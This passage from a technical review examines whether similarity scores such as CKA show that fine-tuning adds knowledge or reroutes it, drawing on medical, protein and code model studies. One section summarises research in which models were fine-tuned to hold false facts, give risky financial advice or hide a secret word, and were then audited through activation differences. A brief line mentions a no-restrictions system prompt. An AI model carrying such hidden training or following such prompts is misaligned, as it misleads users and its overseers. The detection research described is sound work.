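Protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of words, also change least in their first layers. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 14 of them to predict six properties, such as how brightly a fluorescent protein glows. They computed CKA on proteins held out from training, with each amino acid as a separate row. Nearly all the models stayed very similar to their base versions in the first layers and diverged more in the middle and late ones. But proteins contain only about 20 kinds of amino acid, so much of the similarity in an early layer probably just reflects identical tokens.

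Zeisler and colleagues also tested each layer for information about the property. They predicted each protein's value by averaging the measured values of the ten other proteins with the most similar vectors. In the fine-tuned models, the predictions generally improved with depth. The base models showed the same broad pattern, so they infer that fine-tuning amplifies an existing organisation more than it creates one.

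This is better evidence of rerouting than the CKA scores because it shows that the base models' layers already held some of the relevant information, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement this information could explain. Proteins with similar sequences also tend to have similar properties, so a layer can do well on this test merely by representing similar sequences alike.

### Continued pre-training reaches further down

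Touchent and de la Clergerie studied continued pre-training, the kind of training most likely to add facts. They trained a French model related to BERT, with 150 million weights, on about 11 billion tokens of biomedical text. They trained one version entirely on filling in hidden words, the model's original objective. They trained another mostly on predicting the next word, then switched back to filling in hidden words. Both kinds of training changed every layer, and the middle and deep layers changed heavily.

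To measure how much two runs differ by chance, they also trained two models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. The seed determined which words were hidden and which units were temporarily switched off during training. On 500 clinical texts, CKA between these two models was only about 0.50 overall. The two versions trained with different objectives were slightly less similar, at about 0.44.

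Much of the movement in the deeper layers was therefore not specific to the objective. But in the first eight layers, changing the objective made 5 to 44 times as much difference as changing the seed. When Touchent and de la Clergerie froze these early layers during the next-word phase, the phase's performance advantage disappeared.

The next-word phase added 2.8 points to the average score on French biomedical tasks, but only 0.3 to 0.8 on English ones. The researchers attribute the difference to what the base models had already learned. The English model had probably read biomedical papers, while the French one had trained on general web text, so its low layers had more features of the field to acquire. This is a plausible account of acquisition, but the researchers didn't test what either base model knew, and the French and English experiments used different training data and tasks.

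Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, studied mid-training, which mixes specialised text into the later part of a model's original training. They trained small models with and without code in that phase, fine-tuned both versions, and computed linear CKA on programming problems and web text. Fine-tuning changed the final layer less in the version mid-trained on code. They infer that mid-training provides a better starting point, leaving less to change.

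After fine-tuning, the versions with and without mid-training had highly similar representations but did not perform equally well. At 70 million weights, the loss on held-out Python code, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 2.50 with mid-training and 2.66 without. Two models can therefore have highly similar representations even when one has learned noticeably more about the field.

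### Equal accuracy with unequal change

Two models can also reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of internal change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then compared models with similar accuracy on the new task, using random Wikipedia paragraphs as inputs because these were unrelated to the training. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

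The measure was CKNNA, the nearest-neighbour variant of CKA, so these scores can't be compared directly with the CKA scores above. The printed formula also drops any pair of texts that are neighbours in only one of the two models, whereas the formula given earlier counts such pairs against the score.

Shenfeld and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning adds abilities without disturbing the model's overall structure, while supervised fine-tuning causes shifts that show up as forgetting. In their other tests, supervised models did lose much more of their earlier performance than reinforcement-learning models. But changes in representation predicted forgetting poorly. In a small image network, the distance between old and new activations explained only 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task.

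Since both methods reached similar accuracy, much of the change under supervised fine-tuning was probably unnecessary for the new skill. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised models learned from answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so they also had to adopt those models' wording and reasoning style. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a second model on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, the second forgot no more than the first. The drop to 0.56 is therefore weak evidence of new knowledge. The score of 0.94 is equally weak evidence that reinforcement learning added no knowledge, because random Wikipedia paragraphs don't test what changed in chemistry.

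In the protein study, Zeisler and colleagues also compared two ways of fine-tuning each model. One adjusted all the weights, and the other used QLoRA, which stores the base weights at low precision and trains only small added matrices. The two versions generally performed within about 5% of each other, but their layers often differed. In most models, they diverged in the middle or late layers. In Ankh Base, they diverged early and became similar again near the output.

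How much the two methods differed also depended on the task. In the largest ESM-2 model, they gave nearly identical representations at every layer when the task was to predict solubility, but differed much more, and from earlier layers on, when it was to predict brightness or binding. Some of the difference may come from QLoRA's lower precision, which can change representations without any training.

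### Medical and legal models, measured without CKA

Tanwar and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of medical models, but they did not use CKA. They studied eight models from three families. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, they had a base model, a general chat version and a medical version called Aloe. For Phi-3.5, they had only the chat version and MediPhi, the medical model that Microsoft trained from it, so they used the chat version as the base model.

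#### Active units and weights

They first ran 100 million tokens of medical papers through each model and recorded which feed-forward units were active (had an activation above zero). This gave a string of ones and zeros for each layer. They compared strings by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length.

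The distances were small in all three families, but they changed across layers in different ways. In Llama, the distance stayed low through the early and middle layers and rose sharply at the end, much as in BERT. In Qwen, it rose and fell throughout. In Phi, it spiked early and dropped in the final layers.

Edit distance is a lenient measure because insertions and deletions can shift one string along the other. The strings 010101… and 101010… differ at every position, but two edits turn one into the other. Counting the positions where the models disagree would have been stricter. Recording only whether a unit is active also misses changes in how strongly it responds.

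When Tanwar and colleagues set the most active 1% of units to zero, scores on medical tasks fell by 20% on average. Setting the top 5% to zero lowered scores by 62.6%. The researchers conclude that a small share of the units carries important medical information. But they tested only medical tasks, so the models may need these units for any text.

Tanwar and colleagues also compared the weights directly. The cosine similarity between the medical and base weights was 0.9975 for Llama and 0.9998 for Qwen and Phi. If the weights kept roughly the same overall size, training changed them by about 7% in Llama and 2% in the others. They infer that fine-tuning altered only a small subset of the representation space. A cosine near 1 shows that the change was small, but it could still have involved many directions. The models could also have learned many facts, since even a 2% change spread over seven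 billion weights could hold them.

#### Subtracting the fine-tuning change

Next, they subtracted the fine-tuning change from each medical model's weights and retested it on ten medical benchmarks. Subtracting the whole change should restore the base model exactly, so the last two columns of this table should agree:

| Family | Medical model | After subtraction | Base model tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
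| Llama 3 | 72.4% | 25.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 80.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.3% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

They agree to within a point for Qwen and Phi but differ by 44 points for Llama. The prompt probably caused Llama's gap. Tanwar and colleagues prompted the model the same way before and after subtraction, and afterwards only 55% of Llama's answers had a valid format, compared with 95% when they tested the base model separately. The drop to 25.3% is therefore weak evidence of how much medical knowledge the fine-tuning had added.

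The first and last columns give a better estimate of what specialisation achieved: gains of 3.0 points for Llama, 4.9 for Qwen and 0.5 for Phi. Even these averages are shaky, because six of the ten benchmarks seem to have had only 11 to 31 questions each. (A score of 64.29%, for example, is 9 out of 14.)

On the three larger sets of exam questions, the medical versions of Llama and Qwen gained an average of 6.8 and 5.7 points respectively, while MediPhi lost 1.9. Better formatting could explain much of Llama's gain, since about 5% of the base model's answers were invalid. It can't explain Qwen's gain, because the base model already gave valid answers 99% of the time. So Qwen is the clearest case of an improvement that might reflect new knowledge, although better reasoning could also explain it.

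#### New and existing directions

Tanwar and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning had strengthened directions that the base weights already used or added new ones. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions and ranks them by strength. They kept enough of the strongest directions to reproduce each base matrix to within 5%, then calculated what share of the fine-tuning change lay along them. A share near 1 means that training mostly amplified existing directions, while one near 0 means that it mostly added new ones.

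In the medical versions of Llama and Qwen, the attention matrices scored between 0.75 and 0.99. Each feed-forward block in these models has two input matrices, which determine what it responds to, and an output matrix, which determines what it adds to the running vector. The input matrices scored 0.20 to 0.28 and the output matrices about 0.98.

Tanwar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning injects new knowledge mainly through the feed-forward blocks, while attention amplifies existing directions. If so, the model acquires knowledge in one part and reroutes what it already knows in another. Even the feed-forward blocks would do some of both, because they would respond to new patterns but write their output along existing directions.

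However, the shapes of the matrices could explain most of the contrast. Each input matrix in Llama-3-8B turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so the directions it already uses can cover at most 29% of the output space (4,096/14,336). A random change would score no more than about 0.29, and the medical model scored 0.28. For Qwen2.5-7B the same limit is 0.19 (3,584/18,944), and the medical model scored 0.20 and 0.21. The output matrix turns the larger set of numbers back into the smaller one, so its existing directions can cover almost the whole output space. Nearly any change to it would therefore score close to 1.

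These scores are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning the medical models added new directions in one place and amplified old ones in another. The code and mathematics versions of Qwen scored 0.33 to 0.46 on the input matrices, well above the limit for a random change. In those models, training seems to have favoured existing directions even where Tanwar and colleagues expected new ones. A new direction in the weights could also serve a new answer format rather than a new fact.

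#### Shifts in position

Other researchers have compared legal and medical models with base and general chat models from the same families by measuring how far the activations moved. They reduced each model's activations to two dimensions, drew an outline around the points and measured the distance between the centres of the outlines. In most cases the specialised models' activations had moved further than those of the others in their family. The models were generally easy to tell apart by their activations, more so in law than in medicine.

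CKA can stay high despite large shifts like these, because centring removes any movement that all inputs share. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the mean vector shifted by less than 1 in most layers and by more than 12 at the end, where CKA was still about 0.94. A shift that is the same for every input can't by itself distinguish a correct statement about a drug from a wrong one. It could reflect a change in style, or put the model in a state where later layers treat all inputs differently.

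### What recurs and what does not

The most consistent finding is that supervised fine-tuning on a task or on instructions changes the early layers least. This holds for BERT, OLMo 2, nearly all the protein models and, by a different measure, the medical Llama. The medical versions of Qwen and Phi don't clearly show this pattern. Continued pre-training on French biomedical text changed every layer, so the classic BERT finding doesn't reliably predict the effects of continued pre-training, the kind of specialisation most likely to add knowledge.

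These studies can't be used to rank training methods by how much they change a model, because they measure similarity in different ways and on different inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both report a similarity of 0.94, but one figure is a neighbour score on unrelated text after reinforcement learning, and the other is linear CKA on test questions at the last layer after supervised fine-tuning. Only comparisons within a study, with the same measure and inputs, show that one method changed a model more than another.

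Model size also has no consistent effect. In the French biomedical models, the gap between the two training objectives was wider at 350 million weights than at 150 million. In the ESM-2 protein models, the gap between full fine-tuning and QLoRA showed no steady trend with size.

How much a model's representations change is also a poor guide to how much the model improves. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy with very different similarity scores, while the small code models ended up highly similar but performed differently. None of these studies first established which facts the base model could recover and then tracked how the representations of those facts changed.

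## Why a high or low score does not settle the question

Inferring from a high CKA score that specialisation redirected existing knowledge assumes that new knowledge would change how the model represents inputs from the field, and that CKA would detect the change. Both assumptions need testing, because either can be wrong. Inferring new knowledge from a low score is no safer, because the score can fall sharply while the information in a layer stays the same.

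Most of the examples below are small enough to check by hand. They don't depend on the small-sample inflation that Murphy and colleagues corrected, so debiasing changes the scores little except where noted.

### New information under a high score

In the four-prompt example, adding a feature c·b, which encodes whether the diagnosis is correct, to the existing feature a gave a score of 1/√(1 + c⁴). The score is 0.995 if the new feature has a tenth of the old one's variance (c² = 0.1), and 0.99995 if it has a hundredth. Yet in both cases a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations) separates correct from wrong diagnoses perfectly.

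A probe can detect a new feature in a real, noisy layer as long as the feature is strong relative to the noise in its own direction. To change the CKA score noticeably, the feature must also be strong relative to the strongest features in the layer.

The competition is lopsided because CKA squares the variances. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component, meaning one of the directions along which the activations vary most. If λₖ is the variance of that component, then

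CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

Procrustes similarity ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ

Procrustes similarity measures how well one set of vectors matches another after the best possible rotation. Suppose one direction holds half of a layer's variance and fifty others share the rest equally. If noise replaces all fifty, CKA is 0.98 and Procrustes similarity is 0.50. Most readers would take that CKA score as proof of stability, even though the layer would have lost all the information in fifty directions that held half its variance.

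Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and adjusted them until they closely matched recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Even when CKA was close to its maximum, a decoder distinguished the two conditions less well using the adjusted numbers than using the recordings.

The score also depends on where training adds the new information. Suppose training adds c·b to the existing neuron instead of a new one, so that the layer's only feature is a + c·b. The score is then 1/(1 + c²), which is 0.91 at c² = 0.1. The neuron now takes the values 1.32, 0.68, −0.68 and −1.32 for the four prompts, so no single threshold separates prompts 1 and 3 from prompts 2 and 4, and a linear probe can't read the new information. The score falls further here than it does with a new neuron, where a linear probe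 can read that information.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) proves a general version of this insensitivity. The first-order effects of a small perturbation to the activations cancel out in CKA, so the score falls at most with the square of the perturbation's size. Any smooth score that peaks when two representations are identical must behave this way near the peak. In the four-prompt example, where the new feature has its own neuron, the drop is even smaller, about c⁴/2, so halving the feature's size makes the drop sixteen times smaller.

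Usama and Chang studied system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message. They ran 17 language models on 100 queries with and without each of 20 system prompts, and counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. Safety instructions changed only 7.3% of layers on average. Yet at every layer, linear probes could identify which category of prompt the model had received.

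Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested the same weakness by removing information instead of adding it. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the weakest, and counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models pre-trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative sentences had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the change after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when accuracy was 70%.

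They pair this test of sensitivity with a test of specificity, since a good measure should respond little to differences that don't matter, such as the random seed. CKA did well on specificity, but a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis did badly. It rated the seventh layer of one BERT model as further from the seventh layer of another than from any other layer in its own model.

### A low score with nothing new

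Take a layer with ten independent features of equal variance and multiply one of them by ten. The squared entries of YᵀX then add up to 9 + 100 = 109, in units of the original variance, while the two norms in the denominator are √10 and √(9 + 10,000):

CKA = 109 / (√10 · √10,009) = 0.34

The layer has gained and lost nothing, since dividing the feature by ten restores the original.

This change could be a simple case of rerouting. If the next layer's weights stay the same, the amplified feature has ten times as much influence as before. A base model that represented the right diagnosis too weakly to affect its answer might improve this way, and a tester who took the low score to mean new knowledge would be wrong.

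System prompts can lower the similarity score without changing a model's weights or the knowledge stored in them. In Usama and Chang's experiment, prompts that assigned a persona pushed 50% of layers below 0.95 on average, and the instruction to act as a Shakespearean actor pushed 61% below it. Fine-tuning that mainly teaches a model to write like a doctor could plausibly also lower the score.

#### Irrelevant activity and extreme inputs

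Adding activity that has nothing to do with the task also lowers the score. If ninety unrelated features of equal variance join the original ten, CKA falls to √(10/100) = 0.32, although the ten are still there. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to solve a task in a new way by penalising similarity to a reference network. They rejected CKA for the penalty because a network could retain the reference solution in part of its activity and still score arbitrarily close to zero if irrelevant signals filled the rest.

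A few extreme inputs can have the same effect. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved how the score changes when some inputs' vectors move and the others stay in place. If only one vector of typical length moves further and further in one direction, the score approaches √D/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and D is the layer's effective dimension. With 2,000 inputs and D = 100, the limit is 0.005, even though 1,999 vectors have not moved.

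However, in a direction that no other input uses, the vector must reach about 14 times the typical length to bring the score down to 0.71. The debiased estimator leaves out a single outlier of this kind because it changes only its own diagonal entry, but it doesn't leave out two outliers that move together. This is a good reason to clip unusually large activations, as Wang and colleagues did.

Outliers that both models share have the opposite effect and can keep the score near 1 whatever happens to the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite work that traced high similarity among the late layers of large image networks to a few dominant inputs.

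Moving the vectors of a whole group of inputs together also lowers the score. Davari and colleagues generated two clouds of 10,000 points each and moved one away from the other without changing its shape. Linear CKA between the original and the altered data soon fell below 0.2. In a trained image network, they then moved the vectors of one class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. The score dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. In a test set that mixes medical and general texts, fine-tuning could lower the score by moving the vectors of all the medical texts in the same direction.

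#### The same function with almost no similarity

Two layers can have a score near zero even when they pass exactly the same signals to the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, construct a pair of networks that use the same two features. Network A represents the first feature with M neurons and the second with one, while network B does the reverse. Each network divides a feature's outgoing weights equally among its copies, so the next layer receives the same sums in both. An invertible linear map turns either layer into the other. Yet

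CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

which is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100.

The two networks can also be the same network at different times. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps. Their weights can drift continuously through a set of equally good solutions, changing the hidden representations while the output stays the same.

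Davari and colleagues produced such changes on purpose in a small image network with an accuracy of 85.9%. They trained it further to keep its outputs the same while making the CKA scores between its layers match a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.5% when they pushed all the scores as high as possible and 85.4% when they pushed them as low as possible. They also made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy still above 85%. In one of the altered networks, training had moved the representations of some images in a single class far from the rest, much as their theorem would suggest.

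Medical models aren't fine-tuned to produce a chosen pattern of similarity scores, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never encounter the changes they describe. A specialised model also starts from the base model's weights, and in the medical models that Tanwar and colleagues compared, those weights changed only a little. The constructions therefore show that a low score needs an explanation, which may have nothing to do with knowledge, but not that low scores are usually uninformative. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as it often is for models downloaded from the internet.

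### Changes that leave the score at 1

#### Rotation and later use

CKA ignores rotation and reflection, so its score doesn't change when two neurons swap roles. In the four-prompt example, suppose neuron 1 encodes the field and neuron 2 encodes whether the diagnosis is correct. If training swaps them and the next layer still reads correctness from neuron 2, it receives the field instead. It then gets prompts 1 and 4 right and prompts 2 and 3 wrong, which is no better than guessing.

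CKA describes what a layer contains, not what later layers do with it. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two tasks can have identical representations, and hence a CKA of 1, while a measure of alignment between their output layers is 0. Comparing a task with itself also gives a CKA of 1, but the alignment is then 1, so no formula can recover the alignment from the CKA score.

This also undermines the first premise. A model can store new facts in weights after the layer being compared. In the extreme case, training changes only the output matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into scores for each possible next token. If that vector has 4,096 numbers, a suitable matrix can assign any answers to as many as 4,096 prompts, provided that their last-layer vectors are linearly independent. The model would have learned thousands of answers, but CKA would be exactly 1 at every layer.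 Ordinary fine-tuning changes other weights too, but the same reasoning applies to any layer before the weights that store a fact.

#### A shift shared by all inputs

When fine-tuning shifts every vector equally, centring removes the shift and can remove a great deal of evidence with it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as invented rules for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give risky financial advice or hide a secret word.

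The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the training. At the middle layer, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations for each of the first five tokens. They matched each average to the tokens it most resembled. For a model trained on cake facts, these included "culinary" and the Korean word for "art". When they added the average difference to a model's activations while it was writing, the model responded to neutral requests with text like the training data, such as recipes.

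An AI agent based on GPT-5 used the results to try to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the broad aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

If each row of X and Y is the vector at one of these token positions, centring removes the average difference that Minder and colleagues used. CKA could therefore be 1 even in a layer where that difference alone is enough to identify what the model was trained on.

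The shift reveals the topic of the training, but not whether the model learned the facts. It might act as a permanent hint that the conversation is about baking, making the model more likely to use what it already knew about baking. Consistent with this, removing the shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. The absence of a shift is not informative either. Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from overfitting to uniform training data, and they mostly eliminated it by mixing in ordinary pre-training text. Continued pre-training on millions of varied medical pages may therefore produce a much weaker shift.

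#### Facts that no test input brings up

A score measures similarity only on the test inputs, so testing with questions about broken bones won't show that a model has learned fifty facts about a rare disease. Even a few relevant inputs may not be enough. Suppose 3 of 2,000 questions concern the disease, and training drastically changes their vectors by adding to each a new component as long as the vector itself. With an effective dimension of 100, the score would still be about 0.9999.

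### What the scores do support

Very high scores do limit how much can have changed. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear CKA is close to 1, then some rotation and rescaling of one layer must come close to the other. Dividing their bound by the layer's total variance gives

1 − R² ≤ √(2r(1 − s) / D)

Here s is the CKA score, R² is the share of the specialised layer's variance that the rotated and rescaled base layer accounts for, and D is the specialised layer's effective dimension. The difference between the two Gram matrices after rescaling has rank r, which is always smaller than the number of inputs.

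With 2,000 inputs and D = 100, a score of 0.9999 guarantees that at most 6% of the variance is unaccounted for. At 0.995, the limit is 45%. These are worst cases, and the bound is much tighter if the rank stays fixed and no direction in use is very weak. But the bound only limits how much variance new information can occupy, and a feature may need very little variance to change a model's answers.

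A high score guarantees small differences, but Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low score by itself proves little. They also describe a corrected CKA that counts each essential feature once, whatever its scale or number of copies, and equals 1 for their two networks. Using it requires knowing the essential features, and nobody has a list of them for a large language model.

Differences between scores can still be informative when the scores themselves are not, such as the difference from a second fine-tuning run, but the baseline must be strict. The 97% figure in Ding and colleagues' deletion test is partly due to a lenient baseline, because two separately pre-trained models differ far more than two fine-tuning runs from the same base. CKA would have detected the loss sooner against a stricter baseline.

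Early layers need a different kind of baseline. Davari and colleagues compared three image networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, even though the layers' filters looked completely different. A high score in the first few layers of a specialised model may therefore reflect the inputs and the network's design more than what training preserved.

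Across models, larger changes in representation tend to accompany larger changes in behaviour. For the 17 models that Usama and Chang studied, the share of layers that fell below a similarity of 0.95 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how much the prompts changed the models' answers. But the size of the change is a poor guide to what kind of change it was. Safety instructions and a prompt that told the model it had no restrictions produced layer profiles with an average correlation of 0.997.

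In a broader check, Ding and colleagues collected sets of related models or layers, took the best performer in each set as a reference, and tested whether the representations least similar to it also differed most from it in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for language models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Weighted CCA |
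|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pre-training seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pre-training seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Questions about antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Questions about numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

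The third row is the most relevant here because it compares 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT model. Their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, and CKA tracked these differences less well than the other two measures did. None of the measures worked well on the last two tests. CKA is therefore reasonable for detecting large differences, such as those between layers, but poor at detecting the finer differences that fine-tuning produces.

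### Which measures to add

No single number covers all these cases, so a tester should report several. Apart from the rotation and the shift, which apply to any layer, this table uses the examples above:

| What training did to the layer | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Variance predictable from the base layer | What else to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a feature with a tenth of the old one's variance | 0.995 | 0.95 | 91% | A probe for the new property |
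| Multiplied one of ten features by ten | 0.34 | 0.58 | 100% | The variance of each feature |
| Added ninety irrelevant features to ten | 0.32 | 0.32 | 10% | The reverse prediction, which gives 100% |
| Rotated every vector | 1 | 1 | 100% | The cosine between the two models' vectors for each input |
| Shifted every vector equally | 1 | 1 | 100% | The difference between the two means |
| Changed 3 of 2,000 inputs | 0.9999 | 0.999 | Over 99.8% | The distance for each input separately |

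Procrustes distance is the natural companion to CKA for weak new features. After centring both matrices and scaling each to a norm of 1, the squared distance is

d² = min ‖Y − XQ‖² = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖∗

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖ ‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. The sum ‖YᵀX‖∗ is also the Procrustes similarity in the table. When the new feature has a tenth of the old one's variance, d² is 0.093, while CKA falls short of 1 by only 0.005. At a hundredth of the variance, the figures are 0.010 and 0.00005. Cloos and colleagues found in their neural data that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score but not the reverse, so the Procrustes score is the stricter of the two.

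A tester can separate new features from rescaled ones by using linear regression to predict the specialised model's vectors from the base model's. In the table, CKA is far lower for the multiplied feature, which adds no information, than for the new one. Regression ranks them correctly, predicting 100% of the variance for the multiplied feature and 91% for the new one. The tester should fit the regression on some inputs and check it on others, because with fewer inputs than neurons it can fit almost anything. Regularisation, such as ridge regression, also helps.

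Finding the difference between the two means takes almost no extra computation, since the tester has already computed both to centre the data. The length of this difference relative to a typical vector is worth reporting for both medical and unrelated text, because comparing the two helps separate a general shift from one specific to the field.

Probes are the most direct test for a particular piece of information, but the tester has to decide in advance what to look for. A useful variation is to train the probe on the part of each specialised vector that the regression doesn't predict from the base vector. If this probe can tell correct from wrong diagnoses on new questions, the specialised model's layer contains information about correctness that no linear readout of the base model's layer supplies. The base model may still have held that information in another layer, or in a form that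 a linear method can't read.

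## Testing whether the changed layers cause the improvement

A layer profile shows where representations changed, but the layer where they changed most may not have caused the improvement. Suppose training adds a weak feature at layer 8 that marks whether a diagnosis is correct, and leaves the weights of layers 25 to 30 unchanged. If those later layers amplify the feature into an answer, CKA stays near 1 until layer 25 and then falls, so the lowest scores are at layers that training didn't modify.

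To find the cause, a tester has to change something inside one of the models and see what happens to its answers. Such experiments can address two different questions: which parts the specialised model relies on, and which changes produced the improvement. If S is the score on an exam, then

reliance on a part = S(specialised) − S(specialised with the part disabled)

contribution of a part's change = S(specialised) − S(specialised with the part's base weights)

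Suppose the base model scores 40% and the specialised model 60%. Every correct answer depends on layer 5, which training did not change. Disabling layer 5 makes both models fail, but copying its base weights into the specialised model has no effect, because the weights are identical. If copying in the base weights of layer 20 lowers the specialised model's score to 45%, then 15 of the 20 points gained depend on the change in layer 20.

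### Which parts a fine-tuned model relies on

Li and colleagues studied the first question in four models they fine-tuned themselves, with 124 million to 7 billion weights: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Training could change every weight. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive (Yelp and SST-2), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

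Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), treats a model as a network. The nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads (units that work side by side in an attention block), the feed-forward blocks and the output. Each block reads the running sum of everything that earlier blocks have written, so an edge runs from every node to every later one. EAP estimates how much each edge matters:

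1. Take a prompt and make a corrupted copy that lacks the information the task needs.
2. Choose a measure of success. Li and colleagues used the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong answer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on both prompts and record what each node outputs.
4. On the original prompt, compute the gradient of the success measure at each node's input. This is how much the measure would change if that input changed slightly.
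5. For each edge, multiply the change in the sending node's output by the gradient at the receiving node.
6. Average over many prompts, take the absolute value and rank the edges.

In symbols,

score(u → v) = | mean over x of (a_u(x) − a_u(x′)) · g_v(x) |

where x is the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one, a_u the output of the sending node and g_v the gradient at the receiving node. If corruption moves the sender's output by 2 units in some direction, and the success measure changes by 0.5 per unit, the edge scores 1. Two ordinary runs and one gradient computation are enough to score every edge for a prompt, whereas testing the edges one by one would take thousands of runs. The price is that the estimate treats the model as linear.

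Li and colleagues corrupted reviews by masking opinion words, such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film", and corrupted passages by masking the answer. For translation they masked every English word, which removes grammar as well as meaning, so some of the top edges for translation may matter for any English text.

Keeping only the 400 highest-scoring edges and setting the contributions of all others to zero preserved at least 90% of the models' performance. Giving those 400 edges their values from the corrupted run, as a direct check of the linear estimate, reduced performance by 79–86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges reduced it by 44–67%, so only 13 to 38 percentage points of each drop are specific to the edges that EAP selected.

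The important edges clustered in certain layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. For all models and tasks, CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell furthest in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal importance. They judge this from plots and report no correlation coefficient. They also compare changes in attention patterns with edges that include the feed-forward blocks, so some mismatch was likely from the start.

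Many components are involved despite the clustering by layer. In GPT-2 Small, the top 400 edges touch between 80 and 109 of the model's 144 attention heads, depending on the dataset. With so many heads included, overlaps with known mechanisms are hard to interpret. For CoQA, the reported overlap works out at 19 of the 24 induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. But 109 heads picked at random would include about 18 of the 24.

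#### Freezing the components that two tasks share

Li and colleagues also examined how training on one task damages performance on another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on SST-2 cut its translation score on Tatoeba by 99%. Across pairs of dissimilar tasks, the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important edges. To test whether the shared components were responsible, the researchers froze those components and trained only the remaining weights on the first task. In all nine combinations they tried, scores on the second task were higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%.

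These are relative gains, so a rise of 80% could mean going from 10 to 18 on a task where the original model scored 90. The experiment covered only Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, and it had no control that froze an equal number of other components. It tested how changing particular weights affects what the model lost. To explain the improvement on the first task, we would need to know how much that task still improved with those components frozen, which Li and colleagues don't report.

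EAP was applied only to the fine-tuned models, so it is better evidence on the first question than on the second. An edge with a high score may have mattered just as much before training, and running EAP on the original models too would help check this. Li and colleagues cite a study by Xu Wang and colleagues (2025) that tracked circuits, the sets of connected components behind a behaviour, as models learned mathematics. In that study, fine-tuning mainly reorganised the edges between components rather than adding or removing components. This looks like rerouting, though a new connection between existing components could also carry new information.

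### Causal tracing before and after fine-tuning

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, did compare models before and after training. They used causal tracing, which adds random noise to some of the input tokens and then restores the original activation at one token and one layer. The effect of that activation is how far the correct answer recovers:

effect(t, ℓ) = p(correct answer | noisy input, activation restored at token t, layer ℓ) − p(correct answer | noisy input)

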